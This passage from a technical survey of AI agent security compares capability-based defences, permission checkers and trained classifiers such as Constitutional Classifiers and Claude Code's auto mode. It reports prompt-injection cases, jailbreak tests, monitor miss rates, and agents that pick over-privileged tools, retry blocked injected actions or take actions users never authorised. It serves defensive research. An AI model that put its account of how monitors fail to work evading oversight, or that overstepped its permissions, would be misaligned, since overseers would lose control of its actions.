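| Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT | 56.9% | 50.5% | 40.0% | 64.3% |
| o4-mini-high, CaMeL | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% |
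| o4-mini-high, TACIT | 59.0% | 52.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% |

Only one attack succeeded against each system. Odersky and colleagues call the completion rates comparable, but with o4-mini-high TACIT was more than 20 points behind in two of the four groups. CaMeL's sharp drop on travel tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro shows that its results can also depend heavily on the planning model.

TACIT's guarantee ends when the agent starts another program. A test runner, for example, isn't bound by Scala's rules, so TACIT can only check whether the command is on an allowlist. This is a large exception for coding agents, which often run tests and other tools. Odersky and colleagues recommend running such programs in a sandbox. An agent could also leak information slowly through timing, such as by making a computation take longer when a secret has a certain value.

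TACIT's guarantee also depends on Scala's experimental capability checking and on a library of about 1,000 lines that connects programs to the outside world. There are machine-checked proofs about the core of the type system, but not yet a complete proof that the restricted language for agents has the properties TACIT needs.

### Different authority for each agent

A simpler design keeps the shell and ordinary file tools but gives each agent its own permissions. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, a system that does this for teams of coding agents. In the paper's example, one agent runs a project's tests and another edits the code. The agent that runs the tests doesn't need permission to edit code, so it doesn't get it. If the test output contains an injected instruction to change a security key, the agent that reads it can't make the change.

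Before any agent reads the project's files, a language model sees the user's request and the file names, and predicts what the whole task will need. Ordinary software turns the prediction into a fixed set of permissions. Each permission is a pair $(e, \varphi)$, where $e$ is a kind of action (reading, writing or executing) and $\varphi$ is a test on the action's arguments, such as whether a path lies in a certain folder. An agent can delegate a permission $(e, \varphi')$ to a helper only if it is no broader than one the task already has:

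$$\forall a:\ \varphi'(a) \Rightarrow \varphi(a)$$

CapScope resembles a separate allowlist for each agent. Bouras and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't an object-capability system, because agents still refer to files by name and a monitor checks each request against a table.

They tested it with five small repair tasks in Python. Each project contained an injected instruction in one of five places, such as its README or test output. Each system had 75 runs with the model qwen3.5-flash:

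| System | Runs in which the attack took effect | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 | 72 | 145 seconds |
| One denylist for every task | 46 | 70 | 140 seconds |
| One allowlist for each task | 33 | 68 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 seconds |

The denylist barely helped because the researchers chose harmful actions that looked like ordinary project work, and the list covered only familiar dangers. The task-specific allowlist is a fairer comparison, but it still let through 33 attacks because all the agents shared permissions that only some of them needed.

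All three attacks that succeeded against CapScope came through a file of project instructions that agents load automatically. Bouras and colleagues explain that a permission can be broader than its subtask needs, or the injected text can influence which permissions the first agent gives its helpers. In either case, the monitor works correctly but enforces a bad grant. ToolFence has a similar problem with entries added during a task.

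CapScope more than doubled the average time, partly because blocked agents kept trying. Agents attempted the injected action in 34 runs, and in 27 of those they attempted it more than once. Five runs reached the 15-minute time limit, but the median was 208 seconds. Only two of CapScope's seven failed repairs happened because the original prediction left out a necessary permission, but longer projects would probably need permissions that are harder to predict.

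### When a grant is too broad

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines three sets of software for building agents: LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. All three let developers choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether the values in each tool call are authorized. An agent with a tool for changing the account where a business receives its money can therefore change it to an attacker's account, which makes the tool a confused deputy.

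Someone who builds capability systems could reply that these tools were never narrow capabilities. A narrower grant would let the agent send money to one particular account, just as Miller's Solitaire game receives one particular file. That is right in principle, but someone still has to decide which account the agent may use for each task.

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, is an allowlist of values kept where the model can't change it. It also limits payment amounts and guards against repeated calls. ScopeGate denied all 48 unauthorized calls in a fixed test and all 29 from a model that adapted its attempts, and it approved all 10 legitimate calls in another test. These tests are small, and an earlier version of the gate approved a malformed payment amount even though the check is short and simple.

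Mellafe Zuvic argues that no part of such a policy should come from a language model, because whatever corrupts the agent's calls could corrupt the policy too. CapScope and ToolFence both fail this standard because they let a model propose permissions. Their defence is that the model does so before it reads any untrusted text, which addresses prompt injection well but doesn't help if the model itself is untrusted.

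### Whether agents hold back

Broad grants matter more because agents often use more authority than they need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) gave agents a choice between a powerful tool and a less powerful one that was enough for the task. Mainstream agents often chose the powerful tool, and did so more often after a tool temporarily failed. General safety training didn't reliably prevent this, and instructions in the prompt helped only a little after a failure. Training aimed specifically at this choice worked much better.

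The agent at PocketOS reacted to a failure in much the same way.

A follow-up study, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models. Labeling each tool with its privilege level reduced unnecessary use of powerful tools by up to half, while irrelevant labels in the same format had no such effect. In the best case, labels combined with an instruction to use the least privilege raised the share of tasks completed without a risky tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. Even then, nearly half the tasks either failed or used a risky tool, so labels can't replace limits on what the agent can reach.

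### What gets past the boundary

CaMeL, TACIT and CapScope all rely partly on isolation, especially when agents run other programs. Research from July 2026 found that trusted programs outside an agent's sandbox acted on files the agent had written inside it. An agent can therefore cause effects outside its sandbox without directly accessing anything there, so whoever sets up the sandbox also has to consider which programs will use the agent's files.

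Monty is a restricted Python interpreter for agents, written in Rust by the software company Pydantic. It is close to what Josiah Carlson suggested after pysandbox. Because Monty is a separate interpreter, its developers don't have to find and block every dangerous feature of the standard one.

But Odersky and colleagues point out that a sandbox of this kind can't prevent leaks through actions it permits. TACIT's wrappers can stop secret data from leaking this way, so the two approaches work best together.

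None of these designs prevents harm that happens when a person acts on what the agent tells them. The one attack that succeeded against TACIT on AgentDojo was of this kind. A user asked the agent to book a hotel, and an attacker had planted a recommendation for a different hotel in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews in full, including the recommendation. Odersky and colleagues criticize the benchmark for counting this as a successful attack, since the policy allowed the agent to show public reviews to the user.

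No capability failed, but a user could still follow a planted recommendation, or an instruction to send money that appears in a summary. Tallam and Miller suggest checking everything the agent writes for suspicious instructions before anyone reads it. This requires an output filter, which has to assess what the text might lead a person to do.

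## Do trained filters and monitors escape the problem?

A list of banned phrases does little to protect someone who reads an agent's summary, because the same harmful advice can be worded in too many ways to list. Developers therefore train classifiers, models that learn from labeled examples to score how likely a text or action is to be forbidden. A filter then blocks anything that scores above a threshold.

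The main argument for a trained check is that its makers don't have to anticipate every case. The six-rule list for protecting password files missed most ways of reading them because its author had to name each program. A classifier trained on many examples of programs reading secrets might flag a program that appeared in none of them. It can also use context, for instance to allow a command that deletes a scratch file but block the same command when it would delete customers' data.

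### Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a filter that Anthropic built against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. They were most worried about universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on nearly every forbidden question in a field, because these could guide a non-expert through every step of making a weapon. They built the filter in four steps:

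1. They wrote a constitution, a list in ordinary language of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry and restricts explaining how to purify certain chemicals.
2. A language model that had no training in refusing requests wrote questions and answers covering every category.
3. Other software multiplied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also invented new attacks to train on.
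4. They trained two classifiers on the results, along with a large pool of harmless text. One reads the user's prompt. The other reads the answer while the guarded model is still writing it, and can cut it off partway.

The second classifier has to judge unfinished text. In training, it receives a label $y$ for a whole answer of $T$ tokens, and has to predict that label from every possible beginning of the answer. The main part of the quantity that training minimizes is

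$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}\big(y,\; p(\text{harmful} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)\big)$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_t$ are the first $t$ tokens and $\mathcal{L}$ is a penalty for a wrong prediction.

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get a guarded model to answer ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. About 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a real product. A later version refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the model alone and required 23.7% more computation. It blocked more than 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone.

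Anthropic then let the public attack a guarded model for a week. The company's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 339 people held more than 300,000 chats with it. In the first five days, nobody got the model to answer all eight questions. Four people did so in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The test was somewhat easier than a real attack, because software told participants whether the model's answers were detailed enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

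### The cheaper successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that reads each answer together with the prompt, since some answers look harmless on their own. Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the old design and 2 in 226,000 on the new one. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The new design needed 50% more computation than the old one.

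To reduce the cost, the researchers added a linear probe, a simple formula that uses the numbers the guarded model computes anyway as it writes. If $\psi_t$ stands for these numbers at token $t$, the probe estimates

$$p_t(\text{harmful}) = \text{sigmoid}(w \cdot \psi_t + b)$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. One difficulty is that a harmful answer and a harmless one can start with the same words. The training therefore gives most weight to the points where the probe is most confident of harm, so that it doesn't learn to treat harmless openings as suspicious.

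The probe checks everything and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. For that traffic, the final score combines the two:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

When Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on a month of real traffic without letting it act, it would have refused 0.05% of queries. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to break it over about 1,700 hours, and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. Anthropic puts the extra computation at about 1%.

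These are impressive results, but some of the comparisons are weaker than they look. Anthropic describes the refusal rate as 87% lower than the original system's 0.38%. In the researchers' side-by-side comparison, their version of the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, so the drop there is about a third. Finding only one vulnerability is also weak evidence of improvement. If the new system were as vulnerable as the old design, a test of this size would still find one vulnerability or none about 12% of the time. Experts working outside the reward program found universal jailbreaks for an earlier two-stage version, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

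### A classifier in place of the user

Claude Code's auto mode is a monitor that uses a trained model to check an agent's actions before they happen. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the default on every plan.

Anthropic lets the agent use read-only tools and edit files inside the project without a check by the classifier. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier unless a narrow rule already allows them. The classifier's instructions include more than twenty kinds of action to block, a set of exceptions, and a description of which services the user trusts. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking. If that stage decides to block an action, a second stage reasons about the case before making the final decision.

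The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and the results because they might contain injected instructions. A separate probe scans the results for such instructions and warns the agent about them.

Anthropic published these error rates when it introduced auto mode:

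| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also lets through more of the dangerous actions. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number" because it comes from agents that overstepped in real sessions. The sample has only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

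Later results look better. In the study where human testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, the classifier Anthropic was testing blocked 89% of the same commands. In a test by the company Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But that test shows little about the classifier, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even without it.

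Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. It says auto mode is a big improvement for users who would otherwise skip permission checks, but arguably worse for those who read every request carefully. Users approve at least 93% of requests, so probably few of them read that carefully.

### How far a trained filter is still a denylist

Like a denylist, a trained filter allows anything it doesn't recognize as bad. Developers also set its blocking threshold high enough that it rarely refuses ordinary requests. An unfamiliar kind of harm may therefore score below the threshold and get through, just as an unlisted command would.

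A filter can also fail because its makers taught it the wrong distinction. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, tested whether filters could tell authorized actions from unauthorized ones. They described the same operation, such as a refund, both with and without valid permission. Qwen3Guard, a classifier trained to recognize unsafe content, let through all 80 permitted requests and 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. An unauthorized refund doesn't contain unsafe content, so the classifier's categories didn't cover it.

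Defenders reply that a classifier learns what its examples have in common and applies it to new cases. Sharma and colleagues have some evidence for this. They set aside 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques missing from the training data, including some entirely new ones, and the guarded model refused more than 95% of held-out attempts. Among the classifiers that read prompts, larger ones also had a smaller gap between their performance on familiar attacks and on new ones.

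They also found that adding more kinds of rewriting to the training data generally made the classifiers better. This fits both views, because the variety could help a classifier learn the general idea, or each new kind could fill another gap in what is effectively a very long list.

The two views imply different results when developers fix a miss. If the classifier works like a list, the fix should help only with attacks similar to the one that got through, and people should keep finding new kinds at about the same rate, as they did with vm2. If it generalizes, the fix should also reduce misses on kinds of attack its developers have never seen. To test this, outsiders would need to keep a secret set of attacks that differ in kind from the training data, and run them before and after each fix.

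Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, did something close to this with auto mode. It gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks and kept another secret. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the new version caught about half of the secret attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. So the fix generalized to some attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, which a new entry on an ordinary denylist would not do. Anthropic doesn't describe how different the secret attacks were from the shared ones, and the result is much weaker evidence of generalization if they were similar.

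### When the check needs a list of what is permitted

Auto mode also has a rule that works more like an allowlist. The classifier is instructed to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. This works only if the classifier can tell what the user has authorized, which requests often don't make clear.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, using deliberately ambiguous tasks. In one, a user asks an agent to delete old files from a range of experiments. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention this limit. The built-in permission checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that the answer key didn't permit.

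A careful person with the same information might have approved many of these actions too, because for 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule against them appeared neither in the request nor in the agent's tool results. Replacing the checker with a stronger model didn't reliably help. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage, which Claude Code treats as a decision to block. With the stronger model, Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

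The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent was allowed to change, such as one person's files in one environment. The checkers' miss rates on the same actions fell to between 8% and 26%, and the checkers blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents restarted the tasks with the added sentence, none attempted a forbidden action in 384 runs.

The added sentence is effectively a short allowlist in ordinary language. Someone still has to write it for each task. Yang and colleagues took their sentences from the answer key, so those were always complete, but real users will leave things out. Writing a sentence is still much less work than writing ToolFence's fine-grained entries, because a trained checker can apply a sentence about whose files to delete without anyone listing the files.

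### How misses add up

Suppose that a check misses 1% of forbidden actions, and that an adversary makes 100 independent attempts. The chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{100} \approx 63\%$$

The same formula gives these results for other miss rates, including two that Anthropic published for auto mode:

| Miss rate | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
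| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 63% |
| 5.7% | 16% | 44% | 99.7% |
| 17% | 43% | 84% | Nearly 100% |

Limiting the number of attempts can therefore help more than improving the classifier. An adversary who gets three attempts against a classifier with a 1% miss rate has a 3% chance of success, while one who gets 100 attempts against a classifier with a 0.1% miss rate has a 10% chance. Auto mode limits attempts by stopping and turning to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

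The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and often they aren't. If a check always gives the same verdict on the same action, repeating a blocked action achieves nothing. If 1% of actions always pass and the rest never do, 100 tries at one randomly chosen action still have a 1% chance of success. Real checkers fall somewhere between fully independent and fully consistent verdicts. When Yang and colleagues ran the same 24 forbidden actions through Claude Code's checker three times, it missed 13, then 10, then 16.

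Dependence can also help the adversary. Within a week, someone found a jailbreak that worked on all eight of the demo's questions, because a strategy that works on one question is likely to work on the next. Sharma and colleagues' automated attacks succeeded about 4.4% of the time. If a jailbreak had that chance on each question independently, it would work on all eight about once in 70 billion tries. Attackers also learn from their failures, so their later attempts are better.

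Two checks that each miss 1% of forbidden actions would together miss only one in 10,000 if their errors were independent, but classifiers with similar training tend to make the same mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of two separate classifiers were more closely correlated than the probe's scores were with a classifier's. This helps explain why adding the probe improved a classifier more than adding a second classifier did.

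A second check also adds false alarms. Jing and colleagues had one model review 1,215 requests, and it wrongly approved only one. Adding a second model and requiring both to approve each request removed that error but blocked another 171 legitimate requests.

### When harm is rare

Suppose that an agent takes a million actions, of which ten are harmful, and that a monitor has a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. The monitor will raise about

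$$999{,}990 \times 0.005 \approx 5{,}000$$

false alarms. Even if it catches all ten harmful actions, only about one alarm in 500 will be genuine. With auto mode's published rate of 0.4%, there would still be about 4,000 false alarms.

How much this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. In auto mode, Claude Code gives the agent the classifier's reason for blocking an action, and the agent usually finds another way to continue. A false alarm then leads to one retry, and no person has to step in. If a person has to investigate every alarm, 5,000 of them would take months, and after hundreds of false ones the investigator would probably stop looking closely, as users do with permission prompts.

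Developers can reduce false alarms by raising the monitor's threshold, but the monitor will then miss more real problems. OpenAI chose to let its automated code reviewer find somewhat fewer problems in exchange for fewer false alarms, reasoning that people stop using a defense that is slow or noisy.

OpenAI also uses a model to review its own coding agents' work, though only after the agents have acted. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that in five months this system reviewed tens of millions of agent sessions and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them caused by OpenAI's deliberate tests. It raised none at the highest level. A team can manage fewer than one alert per 10,000 sessions, but the rate doesn't measure how much the system missed. OpenAI says the system flagged everything that employees had reported separately, but employees would also struggle to notice well-hidden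 misbehavior.

### Average error and an adversary's success

A miss rate measured on ordinary use may be a very poor guide to how often an adversary will succeed. Amer and colleagues give a lower bound on the expected loss per use, $\alpha\sigma\lambda$, which is the chance of facing an adversary, times the adversary's chance of success, times the smallest resulting loss. The miss rate on ordinary use does not appear in it. The bound holds because successful attacks alone contribute at least that much, and no other case can lower the total. It applies to every kind of policy, including those that a perfect guard could enforce.

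If one use is a session with $n$ independent attempts and a miss rate of $m$, then

$$\sigma = 1 - (1-m)^n$$

A guard that misses 1% of attempts gives an adversary a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. An adversary who chooses attempts well will do better, because $m$ is then the guard's miss rate on their best attacks rather than on typical ones.

Amer and colleagues add that a guard may stop one adversary every time and still be unsound. In Anthropic's demo, for example, no universal jailbreak had been observed to succeed after five days, but at least one had by the end of the week. Tests like this are still useful because they show roughly how much effort an attack takes, and many people who would misuse a model won't put in thousands of hours.

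### If the model is the adversary

For an untrusted model, $\alpha$ is the probability that the model itself is working against the company, rather than the fraction of users who are. If 1% of a company's 1,000 users are adversaries, it faces about ten of them. If there is a 1% chance that the model is an adversary, the company will most likely face none, but otherwise all 1,000 users will be working with one. The expected number is the same in both cases, but in the second the harm comes all at once, so the company can't treat it as a small, steady loss.

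There is also less published evidence about this case. In the tests of Constitutional Classifiers, people tried to get forbidden answers out of a model, so the results don't show how well the filter would work against a model trying to get something past it. Anthropic lists a misaligned model, one that pursues its own goals, among the threats to auto mode, but it tuned the classifier on overeager behavior and honest mistakes because those were the cases it had examples of. Apollo's synthetic attacks were deliberately malicious, so the 7% miss rate is probably a better guide than the results on ordinary sessions, though it is an average over only the attacks that Apollo thought of.

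Amer and colleagues similarly argue that a deception detector's past successes aren't enough to show that it will recognize kinds of deception nobody anticipated.

A model used to check another model may not be independent of it. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, both the agent and the classifier were Claude models. If something in their shared training gave the agent a bad goal or a blind spot, the classifier might have it too. Operators could use a model from another developer as a second check, though Jing and colleagues' results suggest this may block a lot of legitimate work.

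Auto mode's classifier doesn't read the agent's explanations, so it classifies an action the same way whether the agent is confused, prompt-injected or hostile. This makes it well suited to untrusted models. Anthropic points out that it also complements monitoring a model's written reasoning. Checking actions can catch a model that hides its intentions, while monitoring reasoning can catch one whose actions look innocent.

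### What each check adds once authority has been cut

Trained checks are easier to rely on when the agent can't do much harm in the first place. Codex first confines the agent to a sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that replaces the user in approving or denying actions, and reviews only those that would cross the sandbox boundary.

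This reduces the number of false alarms. Suppose that 1% of the million actions need to cross the boundary, including all ten harmful ones. The reviewer then judges only 10,000 actions, and a 0.5% false-alarm rate produces about 50 false alarms instead of 5,000. If the reviewer catches all ten harmful actions, one alarm in six is genuine. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because actions that cross a boundary look more suspicious on average and are harder to judge. The sandbox also reduces $\lambda$, since a harmful action inside it can affect only what the sandbox contains.

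Operators can put two kinds of monitor at such a boundary. One blocks specified actions, such as any connection to an address that isn't on a list. If every action passes through it and it can stop any of them, it will block every attempt at those actions, no matter how often the agent tries, what it intends or how persuasive its reasons are. But it can't distinguish between two uses of the same permitted action.

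The other kind judges what an action means in context. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the Codex reviewer reads the proposed action, the conversation, and relevant tool calls and their results. OpenAI says it can approve a low-risk action, or a high-risk one if the user has authorized it clearly enough. This flexibility lets the agent do more useful work, but it also lets the reviewer trade one consideration against another. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, the reviewer rated 30 forbidden actions as poorly authorized but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them.

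Anthropic limits this kind of trade-off with "hard denies". The classifier is supposed to refuse certain categories of action, such as sending secrets outside the company, even if the user asks for them. It therefore doesn't have to decide whether the user consented, which was the problem in most of the misses that Anthropic examined. But it still has to recognize that an action belongs to the category, so a hard deny is less certain than a veto on a named action.

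Once an agent's authority has been cut, a veto on named actions mostly protects against mistakes in the setup. If the agent has no network connection, a rule against uploading files adds nothing unless someone later turns the connection on. A monitor that judges meaning can add more, because it covers harm the agent can do with authority it needs. Suppose an assistant has to write to a company's customers. A capability design can limit it to those customers' addresses, and a veto can stop it from attaching files, but neither can detect false bank details in a message. A trained filter might catch them, and if it doesn't, the damage is limited to what the assistant can persuade those customers to do.
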